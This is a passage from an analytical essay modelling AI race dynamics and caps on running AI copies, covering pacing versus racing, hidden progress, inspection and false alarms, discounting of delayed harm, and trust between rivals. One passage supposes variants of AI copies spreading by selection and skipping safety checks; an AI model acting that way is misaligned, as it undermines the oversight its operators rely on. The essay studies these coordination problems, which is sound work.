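| between the two cutoffs | racing and pacing |
| above (1 − g)α | pacing only |

These results concern strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the safety threshold. To see where the cutoffs come from, suppose the hazard is constant. Compared with pacing, racing adds 1 − g to a firm's capability per unit of time. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and the extra growth is worth the danger if the hazard is lower than that. A firm that races from a tie also cannot fall behind, so it can secure at least the payoff from joint racing whatever its rival does, and a promise of joint pacing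 will not stop it from racing.

The upper cutoff comes from the case of a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, both firms are safe until the rival catches up. This costs the leader (1 − g)α in profit growth. If the hazard is higher than that, slowing down is worthwhile, so always racing is no longer a best reply to a rival that always races.

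Let α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. To see which of the earlier games this resembles, suppose each firm must choose one speed and keep it forever, and that both start level on the threshold. The table gives a firm's total discounted profit divided by its initial rate of profit.

| Hazard | Both pace | It alone races | Both race | Only its rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
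| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | deadlock |
| 0.7 | 0.400 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.270 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | assurance game |

The "racing only" region is thus a deadlock between the firms, since both earn more by racing, even though everyone else might want them to stop. In the middle region, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they could not respond to each other. Because they can respond at once, a grim trigger can enforce restraint. Chicken does not appear because danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a second racer that stays level with the first adds no danger, as in the weakest-link case.

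Faster safety progress favours pacing. If g were 0.9 instead of ½, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience does not affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant, because a violator whose rival responds at once gets no early profit to weigh against later losses. If the hazard rises during a race, more patient firms are more willing to pace.

### Hidden progress

AI firms use models internally before they release them. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a new model becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed lag L. A firm that races in secret has a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival sees anything. The rival can then race too, but the lead lasts because both firms are now moving at full speed.

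With a constant hazard λ (lambda) in the middle region, pacing survives if

e^(−kL) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), with k = r − α + βg + λ.

This is the grim-trigger condition again, but in continuous time. T, R and P are the payoffs in the table above from racing alone, pacing together and racing together. At a hazard of 0.9, the ratio is about 0.232 and k is 2.4, so the longest lag that sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.7, the longest lag is about 0.20.

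The unit of time is arbitrary, so these lags are easier to interpret as profit. After a hidden race of 0.61 units, the violator's profit is about 84% higher than under pacing. After 0.20 units, it is about 22% higher. At the lower hazard, then, the threat of a race stops deterring violations while the hidden advantage is still modest. At a hazard of 0.5, any lag breaks pacing. Once the hazard reaches 1, pacing holds regardless of the lag, because a firm would not want to race alone even in secret. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, however high the hazard.

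Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators working inside the company. Their related paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) adds doubts about whether the opponent is rational.

### When copies multiply unseen

Hidden copying could be harder to answer than hidden research because the gain from extra copies can compound, while a violator in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot go faster than speed 1. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with δ at 0.9, a lone violator that reinvests could have a net gain that starts at 1 and grows every period until the other party finds out. Both would then get −4, as before.

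| Growth of the hidden gain per period | Longest lag the grim trigger tolerates |
|---|---|
| none | 15 periods |
| 10% | 11 periods |
| 100% | 5 periods |

If the violator also kept a lead after discovery, the tolerable lags would be even shorter. But a rival with spare chips might be able to match the violator within minutes, which would make this lead less durable than a lead in research.

Spare chips also shorten the warning of a violation. In Gan's model of a pause, one country is six months behind the other and computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that kept to the pause. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although neither country's AI has improved. Under a copy cap, the warning could shrink more abruptly. If a firm kept buying chips at that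 rate while its limit stayed at 1,000 copies, after two years it would own enough hardware for 16,000 and could start most of them in a day.

Gan also shows that detection need not be certain to deter cheating. In his example, a country gets 3.2 from a successful secret advance, 2.5 from cooperating, and 1.0 if its rival discovers the advance and races back. The country gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 32%. This is the same ratio as before, with the probability of punishment replacing its discounted weight. In the copy example, the ratio is 20%. At Gan's threshold, though, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, so a government that is more afraid of a breakout than confident that its rival will make this calculation would probably insist on closer monitoring.

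Whether detection is timely depends on what the violator can still undo. Writing about limits on training, Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. A firm caught that late can still switch off extra copies, but it cannot undo what they have discovered.

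### False alarms

Inspectors can also report a violation that never happened, for instance by counting one system as several copies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it is difficult to verify anything about all the running instances of a model.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem in cartels. The members of a cartel agree to produce less so that the price stays high, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone cheated or only that demand was weak. If the members never responded to low prices, everyone would cheat, so in the model they start a price war whenever the price falls far enough, then return to cooperating after a while. The threat of a price war keeps the members from cheating, but weak demand still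 sets off price wars.

A copy cap might need the same forgiveness. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a violator each period, and wrongly report a violation in 5% of periods when both parties are keeping the cap. With a grim trigger, the first false alarm permanently ends the agreement, which happens after 20 periods on average. If δ is 0.9, each party expects to lose about 1.24 per period, compared with nothing if there were no false alarms. If the parties instead break the cap for only one period after each alarm, the expected loss falls to about 0.17.

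The shorter punishment still deters violations. A party that breaks the cap for one period gains 1 and raises the chance of a punishment by 45 percentage points. The punishment reduces its payoff by about 3.8, so its expected loss after discounting is about 1.55, which is more than it gains. If inspectors caught only 30% of violations per period, one period of punishment would not be enough, but two would.

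Another remedy is to wait for better evidence. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) describes strategies in which players run a statistical test on what they observe and punish only when the test finds a deviation. Under mild conditions on the test, a version of the folk theorem still holds. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extends the theorem to cases in which players learn of a move after a random delay. But both results are about patient players. Collecting more evidence lengthens the detection lag, and if the violator's copies are doubling every period, the parties may not have time for many more observations.

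### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why states seldom let inspectors in everywhere, even though doing so would help detect violations quickly and accurately. They argue that fear of secret cheating is not enough by itself to make arms control rare, since a state can open its territory to inspection. In their model, if inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

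In practice, inspectors also learn other things, such as where a base is weakest. A deal therefore needs inspection that is thorough enough to deter cheating but doesn't reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit the knowledge, by attacking or by building arms of its own. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, no deal is possible, even if both states would be better off with one.

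Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor its construction without inspections. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him.

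The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

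Limits on AI copies seem closer to limits on aircraft than to limits on battleships. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a shipyard, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that inspectors could struggle to find one underwater. But from outside, 1,000 copies look much like 1,500, and the same chips may serve customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this mix of civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. Daley applies their work, and Coe and Vaynman's, to AI, and notes that even summary records could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments or how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis by AI would make cheating easier to find, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, so states might share less.

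The best remedy would be to show inspectors only what a cap requires them to know, which is how many copies are running and perhaps how fast, but not what the copies are working on. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a device for data centres with no outside connection that would let out only a minimal, verifiable statement of compliance. That statement would not cover a secret site elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres apart from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors have less to see by accident. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, but the CIA reportedly infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq, and each side would have to believe that the inspector was honest and that the other side had not infiltrated it.

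Two firms under one government should find this easier than states would. Inspectors there might expose mostly trade secrets, and a court can punish an auditor who leaks them. States have no such court, and they will also disagree about how much certainty is enough. Daley recalls that during the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology.

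### Answering a violation in chicken

All of this assumes that a party that sees a violation will want to respond. In a game of chicken it may not, because breaking the cap too would raise its loss from 4 to 6. The threat to break the cap in return is therefore not credible against a violator that will not back down, and better detection would reveal the violation sooner without making the threat credible.

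Gan reaches the same conclusion about a pause. His main example is a prisoner's dilemma, so a country that discovers a secret advance prefers to race in response. But he also considers a more dangerous scenario, in which racing at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After about six months of safety research during the pause, a race becomes survivable enough that the leader's threat to race is credible. With the monitoring costs in his main example, the agreement could hold only from about month 6 to month 10, and something other than deterrence would have to sustain it before then.

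Another possible punishment is for the injured party to break the cap too and stay firm until the violator gives way. If the violator expects this, it gains 3 per period while the breach is hidden and loses 4 per period afterwards, so the violation brings no net gain if δ^L is at least 3/7. With δ at 0.9, this holds for a lag of up to eight periods. But it is also an equilibrium for the injured party to give way and the violator to keep gaining 3 per period for ever. The outcome depends on which party can convince the other that it will not retreat, and a violator that has had months to sign contracts and reorganise its business around the extra copies has an advantage.

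The parties could agree in advance to make the response automatic. An agreement might, for example, release both from the cap as soon as an inspector confirms a violation, and each party could arrange contracts for extra copies that take effect that day. That would make the threat credible, because nobody would have to decide to carry it out. But after a false alarm, each party would lose 6 per period until they managed to stop the response.

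## Do the parties count harm that arrives decades later?

The examples so far have assumed that the gain from breaking the cap and the harm from selection arrive together. But a firm can sell the work of extra copies within days, while fast-multiplying variants may take years to spread and longer to do serious damage. A party may give this harm less weight because it comes later, which can change the game the parties are playing.

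### How delay changes the game

A party's discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which it lowers the weight of later gains and harms. It counts harm that arrives in d years at e^(−rd) of its full size. In the earlier assurance game, a is 3, b is 1, the first harm is 6 and the total harm is 8. If the harm arrives in 50 years and the discount rate is 2%, the harm has a weight of 37%, so a party counts the first harm as 2.2 and the total harm as 2.9. The gain of 4 arrives at once and keeps its full value. A party would now gain by breaking the cap alone, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

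If the weight on future harm falls below two-thirds, the first harm counts for less than 4 and no longer deters a lone violator. Below one-eighth, the total harm counts for less than the extra output of 1, and neither party wants a cap. With a delay of 50 years, the game is an assurance game at discount rates below about 0.8%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 4.2%, and a deadlock above that. If the harm is only 5 years away, the thresholds are about 8% and 42%.

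The other games change too. These limits are for a delay of 50 years, with the same a and b.

| Full harms | Game without discounting | Prisoner's dilemma from | Deadlock from |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 = 6, h2 = 8 | assurance game | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| h1 = 1, h2 = 7 | chicken | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| h1 = 5, h2 = 10 | harmony | 0.4% | 4.6% |
| h1 = 3, h2 = 5 | prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 3.2% |

Discounting reduces both harms by the same proportion and doesn't change the gain, so it can give a party a motive to break the cap but never remove one. In chicken, a party keeps to the cap when the other breaks it because a second violation would add a harm of 6. Once discounting brings that harm below 4, the party does better by breaking the cap too.

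Discounting future harm raises the confidence that each party needs in the other, even when the discount rate is too low to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. The confidence needed is 50% without discounting, 72% at a rate of 0.4%, and 92% at 0.7%.

### Impatience, doubt and harm to others

A party may count late harm for little because it is impatient, because it doubts that the harm will happen, or because the harm will fall on someone else. These effects multiply. If p is the probability of the harm and s is the share of it that the party bears or cares about, the weight is

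s · p · e^(−rd).

Suppose the harms of 6 and 8 include the harm to everyone. If a party discounts future harm by 0.5% a year, is 90% sure of the harm, and cares about 90% of it, it gives harm 50 years away a weight of 63%. Discounting, doubt, or partial concern would not change the game alone, but together they turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The remedy depends on why a party gives little weight to late harm. Better evidence about selection can reduce doubt, but it won't change the behavior of a party that cares little about the 2070s. Such a party needs a cost that arrives early, such as the loss of a bond. If a firm ignores harm because it falls on others, a tax or a duty to compensate victims makes the firm pay for it.

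Some doubts work just like a discount rate. Suppose that every year there is a 2% chance that something makes the harm irrelevant, such as a reliable way to stop copies from changing. The chance that the harm still matters is then about 90% after 5 years and 37% after 50. But a party that thinks there is only a 37% chance that selection does any harm at all will give the same low weight to harm 5 years away as to harm 50 years away.

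Official discount rates have mixed these things together. Britain's included one percentage point for catastrophic risk. This covered existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts, according to *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the British finance ministry. The report recommends that the rate reflect only timing and the risk a project shares with the wider economy. Most other considerations would go into the estimate of costs and benefits.

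Harm to others can begin immediately. Shulman and Bostrom describe how economic pressure could lead operators to erase obsolete digital minds very often and give their hardware to newer ones. Huge numbers of mature minds capable of long lives might then die almost as soon as they start running. If that wrongs them, the harm begins on the day a firm starts its extra copies, and even a perfectly patient firm might ignore it. Calendar years would also measure the loss poorly, since a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in a single calendar year.

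### The rates that governments and firms use

No government seems to have published a discount rate for agreements on AI, but several publish one for public projects. In November 2026 Britain cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). Freeman and Groom, whose review led to the cut, had proposed 3% for the first 30 years and 2.5% for years 31 to 75. They proposed 1.5% and then 1% for "social insurance" projects, whose benefits are greatest in a disaster. Their examples include pandemic preparedness, and a copy cap might also qualify.

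Under Circular A-4, the American guidance from 2003, agencies should discount future costs and benefits at both 3% and 7% a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric to Side Burner*. A 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2% and dropped the 7% rate, according to an article also titled *Circular A-4* (2025). In 2025 an executive order restored the 2003 version, as the economist Kenkel notes.

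Gormsen and Huber's team read 74,000 paragraphs from conference calls to collect figures that managers had given analysts and investors (*Corporate Discount Rates*, 2025). On average, firms required a 15.7% return on new projects and put their cost of capital at 8.4%. The gap exists partly because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's forecasts and raise the required return to compensate. The rate that firms apply to later profits is therefore probably between the two figures.

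The table applies these rates to the assurance game with harms of 6 and 8. The firms' figures include inflation, so the table subtracts 2% a year to make them comparable.

| Rate | Weight at 50 years | Game | Weight at 5 years | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, social insurance (proposed) | 52% | prisoner's dilemma | 93% | assurance game |
| Britain, standard (proposed) | 25% | prisoner's dilemma | 86% | assurance game |
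| United States, 3% | 23% | prisoner's dilemma | 86% | assurance game |
| United States, 7% | 3% | deadlock | 71% | assurance game |
| Firms' cost of capital | 5% | deadlock | 74% | assurance game |
| Firms' required return | 0.2% | deadlock | 53% | prisoner's dilemma |

If the harm is 50 years away, the game does not remain an assurance game at any of these rates. An American agency that followed its guidance would get a prisoner's dilemma at one of its two rates and a deadlock at the other. If the harm is 5 years away, the game remains an assurance game at every rate except the firms' required return.

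These rates are indirect evidence. Officials use theirs to appraise roads and hospitals, and a government facing an election or a dangerous rival may be less patient than its official rate implies. A firm's required return includes compensation for risk, and it does not show how the firm would weigh a disaster it had helped to cause. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) finds that most firms update their required return less than once every five years, even though they revise their estimated cost of capital more often. Cheaper borrowing would therefore not quickly make firms more patient.

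### The dispute over future welfare

Economists often build a government's discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + μg.

Here ρ (rho) is pure impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and μ (mu) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom set μ at 1.25, which means an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. They set g at 1.5% and ρ at 0.5%.

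Ramsey himself argued in 1928 that ρ should be zero, according to the review's *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review*. The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed, arguing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that distance in time matters no more in itself than distance in space. But setting ρ at zero would not restore the assurance game, because with Freeman and Groom's other figures, μg alone is almost 1.9%, which gives harm 50 years away a weight of 39%.

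In the dispute over climate change, Nicholas Stern's 2006 review used a discount rate of about 1.4% a year, including almost nothing for pure impatience. William Nordhaus preferred about 5.5%, closer to the return on capital in markets. Stern's rate gives harm that a copy cap would prevent 50 years from now a weight of about 50%, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Nordhaus's rate gives it a weight of about 6%, which makes the game a deadlock. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 experts and found that more than three-quarters would accept 2%, which also makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

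One mathematical argument favours some impatience. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that a ranking of endless streams of consumption can satisfy certain plausible conditions only if ρ is above zero. Oddly, one of those conditions implies that the ranking can place almost nothing for ever above a decent level today followed by nothing. A finite horizon avoids the problem. Even a ρ of 0.01% would satisfy the theorem, and it would hardly reduce the weight given to harm 50 years away.

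The economist Martin Weitzman argued for discount rates that decline with time. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, harm 50 years away has a weight of either 61% or 8%. The average weight is 34%, which is what a constant rate of 2.1% would give, even though the average of the two rates is 3%. Over 200 years the equivalent constant rate drops to 1.3%, because the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average weight. The decline matters a great deal for harm centuries away, but at 50 years the example is still a prisoner's dilemma.

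The growth rate, g, could matter more than any of this. If AI raised g to 10%, the formula would give a discount rate of 13%, and harm 50 years away would count for almost nothing, because people that much richer could easily bear a loss. But if selection had left them poorer, g would be negative, and the right discount rate could be negative too. Money may also be a poor substitute for what selection destroys, such as control over one's own institutions. For ecosystems, Freeman and Groom recommend letting the value of a loss rise with income. If the value of what selection destroys rose by 1.5% a year, the weight on harm 50 years away would increase from 25% to 53% on their standard schedule.

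They also think ordinary discounting handles irreversible outcomes such as extinction badly, and they recommend methods that count the value of keeping options open. A party that could undo extra copying later would have less reason to hold back now than one that might soon be unable to recall its copies.

### Patience makes threats count

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a patient party also gives more weight to the punishment that follows a violation. Suppose the parties choose every year whether to keep the cap, and each year of violation brings a gain at once and harm 50 years later. The harms before discounting are again 6 and 8. The table gives the yearly payoffs after discounting, and the longest detection lag at which a grim trigger deters a violation.

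| Discount rate | Breaking alone | Both breaking | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.36 | −3.85 | 246 years |
| 2% | 1.79 | −1.94 | 37 years |
| 3% | 2.66 | −0.79 | 8.6 years |
| 4% | 3.19 | −0.08 | 8 months |

It matters how quickly the longest lag falls as the parties become less patient, even though nobody needs a threat that works after 246 years. If the payoffs stayed at 1 for breaking the cap alone and −4 for both breaking it, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, the longest lag would fall only from 161 years to 40. Late harm makes it fall much faster, because a less patient party gains more by breaking the cap and has less to fear from everyone breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that patience favours pacing when the danger rises during a race.

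### Patient parties bargain longer

Patience can also delay an agreement. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two versions of a deal before they can start to enforce it. Each prefers a different version, and neither gets any benefit until one gives in. If they don't settle at once, the average wait is

(x − y) / (r · (1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y))),

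where x and y are the yearly values to a state of its better and worse version when the two versions mirror each other, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. With x at 1, y at 0 and both costs at 5, the wait averages one year at a discount rate of 10% and ten years at 1%. A patient state expects to enjoy better terms for longer, and it minds another year of waiting less.

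For copy caps, the two versions might be the equal and proportional caps described above. But in Fearon's model, delay hurts the parties immediately. If the harm from having no cap is 50 years away, impatient parties also have little reason to hurry. In the example above, each party loses 8e^(−50r) − 1 from a year without a cap. With x and y unchanged, the average wait is 13 years at a discount rate of 1%, 21 years at 3% and 151 years at 4%, and operators would be running extra copies throughout.

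Fearon notes that states can usually offer compromises, though his model doesn't allow them to. When both sides know each other's costs, models with compromise offers typically predict immediate agreement. When they don't, a state may still hold out to show that it can do without a deal. A shorter agreement gives the parties less to hold out for, so a five-year cap might be easier to negotiate than a permanent one. Fearon adds that cooperation need not unravel under a limited term if the end date is even slightly uncertain.

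His argument also makes failed talks harder to interpret. States that expect a deal to last may bargain so hard that they look deadlocked, while those that expect it to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously and may sign something vague. In a later model by Tingley, patience can make open conflict more likely, because a party that expects its rival's bargaining strength to grow has more reason to fight now if it cares more about the future. A firm whose rival is about to open much larger data centres might break a cap early for the same reason.

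### How fast selection could act

The boundaries between the games depend on the discount rate multiplied by the delay, and the delay may be more uncertain than the rate. The earlier variant with a 10% advantage per round grows from 1% of all copies to half in 48 rounds. Assuming the harm arrives then, the table shows how the boundaries of the assurance game change with the length of a round.

| Length of a round | Time until the harm | Assurance game below | Deadlock above |
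|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48 years | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 4 months | 16 years | 2.5% | 13% |
| 1 month | 4 years | 10% | 52% |
| 1 week | 11 months | 44% | 225% |

A round is the time it takes operators to shift their hardware towards the variants that do better. A round might last several months if this happens only when a firm releases a new model, or days if agents adopt each other's instructions and notes while they work. Rounds could be very short because operators can replace copies immediately, but that doesn't show that they are short in practice.

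The size of the advantage matters as much. A variant that leaves 1.5 times as many copies as the rest takes only 11 rounds to reach half the population, while one that leaves 1.01 times as many takes 462. If rounds are monthly, the first takes about one year and the second about 38. Nobody seems to have measured the length of a round or the size of the advantage among commercial AI copies. An owner that often resets its copies to a trusted state could slow the process.

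The harm may also come well after the variant has spread. If half of all copies skip a safety check, nothing may go wrong until a fault appears that the check would have caught. But harm that arrives within four years is discounted less, and it will also fall on many of the same executives, shareholders and ministers who decided to break the cap. They may see the early signs while they can still switch the extra copies off.

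## What if neither side knows how the other sees the game?

Two firms can study the same evidence about selection and still be in different games. With the harms of 6 and 8 used above, a firm that counts late harm at 80% of its full size is in an assurance game, and a firm that counts it at 40% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can observe the other's discount rate, so the first may break a cap it would like to keep because it suspects that the second is about to break it.

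### How sure a party must be

R, T and P are again a party's payoffs if both keep the cap, if it breaks the cap alone and if both break it. Let S be its payoff if it keeps the cap while the other breaks it. If p is the probability that the other keeps the cap, keeping it is worth pR + (1 − p)S and breaking it is worth pT + (1 − p)P. Keeping is better if p(R − T) is greater than (1 − p)(P − S), so p has to exceed

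p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

P − S is what a party loses if it keeps the cap while its rival breaks it, compared with breaking it too. R − T is what it loses if it breaks the cap while its rival keeps it. In the assurance example, R is 0, T is −2, P is −7 and S is −9, so both differences are 2 and p* is 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, as before.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In the terms used here, that is the belief that the rival is in an assurance game and not a prisoner's dilemma. Trust in this sense sets an upper limit on p but does not determine it, because even in an assurance game B would break the cap if it distrusted A. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is in an assurance game and, if so, an 80% chance that B trusts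 A. Then p is only 48%, and A does best to break the cap.

### How small doubts spread

In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström model two players who each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Almost every type of player would prefer that neither side arm, but there is a small chance that a player will arm whatever happens. Baliga and Sjöström find conditions under which this small chance makes an arms race certain.

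To illustrate the mechanism with the copy model, suppose the first harm is 6, the total harm is 8, and each party's gain from breaking the cap, G, is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 6.1. Each party knows only its own G. Only 3% of parties have a G above 6, and they break the cap whatever their rival does. The rest are in an assurance game, with p* equal to (G − 2)/4.

Nobody can therefore be more than 96.8% sure that a rival will keep the cap. A party with G above 5.87 needs to be surer than that, so it breaks the cap too, which lowers how sure everyone else can be.

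| Step of reasoning | Parties that break have G above | Largest possible share that keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 96.8% |
| 2 | 5.87 | 92.6% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 87.2% |
| 5 | 5.21 | 71.4% |
| 7 | 4.39 | 44.9% |
| 9 | 3.03 | 0.9% |

At the tenth step nobody keeps the cap, although 97% of parties would have kept it if they had been sure of their rivals.

Schelling's example of surprise attack gave a milder result. The two sides knew each other's payoffs, and one side's fear did not increase the other's. Here, each party's fear makes the other more afraid because their payoffs differ and each sees only its own.

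The collapse happens only if no party would keep the cap regardless of what it expected the other to do. If G could be anything from 1.5 to 6.1, about 11% of parties would have a G below 2 and would keep the cap whatever they expected. Because of them, the chain stops at a G of 5.33, and 83% of parties keep the cap. So it may be more useful to know that some rivals would restrain themselves anyway than to rule out the last few aggressive ones. Real governments and boards also probably don't reason through ten steps, though the most tempted parties need only one or two.

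### Stopping a race against a rival that may never stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study similar doubts in a race that unfolds over time. Two firms improve their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. Profits and disaster work much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, but there is no safety threshold. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it lasts until both firms have stopped.

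If both firms are rational and each sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends by the time the hazard reaches the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit. Suppose that rate is 0.5, while the hazard starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.4. The hazard reaches 0.5 after about four units of time. If a firm stops at that point, it knows that its rival will see this and do best to stop too, because the rival has nobody left to race against.

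If news of a stop arrives after a random delay, a firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a hazard already high enough for both firms to prefer stopping together at once. The hazard is 1, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. The table gives the resulting values as multiples of a firm's current rate of profit, with a mean delay of 2 units of time.

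| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm stops when it hears | 5.45 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival stops when it hears | 3.24 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

When both firms know that the other is rational, delayed news does little damage in this example. Every equilibrium ends the race unless the mean delay exceeds 15 units, which is 15 times the average time to disaster if racing continues. Each firm would still rather stop second, so they may hold out for a while, but when news is fast the expected overrun is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

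Doubt about the rival does more harm. Suppose each firm might be a type that never stops, and let trust be the probability that the rival is rational. The two firms might plan to stop on the same date, but a firm that doubts its rival could instead keep racing and stop only after hearing that the rival has stopped. With R = 10, T = 5.45, P = 1.18 and S = 0.74, the formula for p* gives 8.7%. A firm could also stop first and hope that the other follows. It then compares 3.24 with 1.18 if the rival is rational, and the trust it needs is 17.4%.

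These two thresholds divide trust into three zones:

- Below 8.7%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 8.7% and 17.4%, rational firms may stop at once or race for ever, and both are equilibria.
- Above 17.4%, stopping first pays if the rival is likely enough to hold out, so two rational firms seldom race for ever. If x is the odds that a rival is rational and x̄ is the odds at the threshold, the probability that they do is at most (x̄/x)². At 50% trust, that is about 4%.

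Faster news moves the thresholds in opposite directions.

| Mean delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

A firm that stops first gains from faster news, because its rival follows sooner. But faster news also means that a firm loses less by waiting to check. That raises T, which narrows the gap between R and T and increases the trust needed to stop together. Two firms with 8.3% trust in each other can stop together at a mean delay of 4. Once the delay falls below about 2.3, each would rather wait for confirmation, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about 0.56. Moderate improvements in monitoring could therefore make early stopping harder before further improvements make it easier.

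The percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, and parties to a copy cap might need much more trust. The effect of faster news is more likely to carry over to a copy cap. In the repeated games above, early detection made cheating less attractive by exposing violations. Here, faster news reveals restraint, which tempts a party to let its rival go first. Inspectors of a copy cap would reveal both violations and restraint. The drafters could reduce the temptation to wait by having both limits take effect on the same day and counting any party still above its limit as a violator.

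Copying differs from this race because a firm can restart copies it has switched off. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume, the threat of resuming may help them stop earlier, but it may also keep a race going beyond the usual limit.

Harm from selection may also outlast the copying that caused it, for instance if unwanted traits survive in notes and fine-tuned versions. In another extension, the hazard remains after both firms stop. A firm then stops only if the rate at which its progress raises profit is no greater than the growth of the hazard divided by the sum of the discount rate and the hazard. For example, suppose the profit rate is 0.15, the discount rate is 0.1 and the growth of the hazard is 0.06. If the hazard is 0.2, the firm stops, because 0.06/0.3 is 0.2, which is above 0.15. If the hazard is 0.5, it keeps going, because 0.06/0.6 is only 0.1. Firms that already face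 a high hazard have less future profit to protect, so evidence that much of the damage is done could make them less willing to stop.

### What AI leaders said in 2026

The year's public statements are about the pace of AI development rather than the number of copies, but they are a good test of how much one side can learn from what the other says.

At Davos in January, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In a separate session with Amodei, he said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. The World Economic Forum published a machine-made transcript of that session. In it, Amodei says that he would like more time but cannot slow down while geopolitical adversaries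 build the same technology, because an agreement with them would be hard to enforce. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he adds, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he is "very confident" that the two could work it out. In the terms of the model, his p is high for Hassabis and low for China. (Transformer credits Amodei with the remark that a slower pace would be "better for the world", and *Racing to Ruin* repeats this, but the transcript gives the line to Hassabis.)

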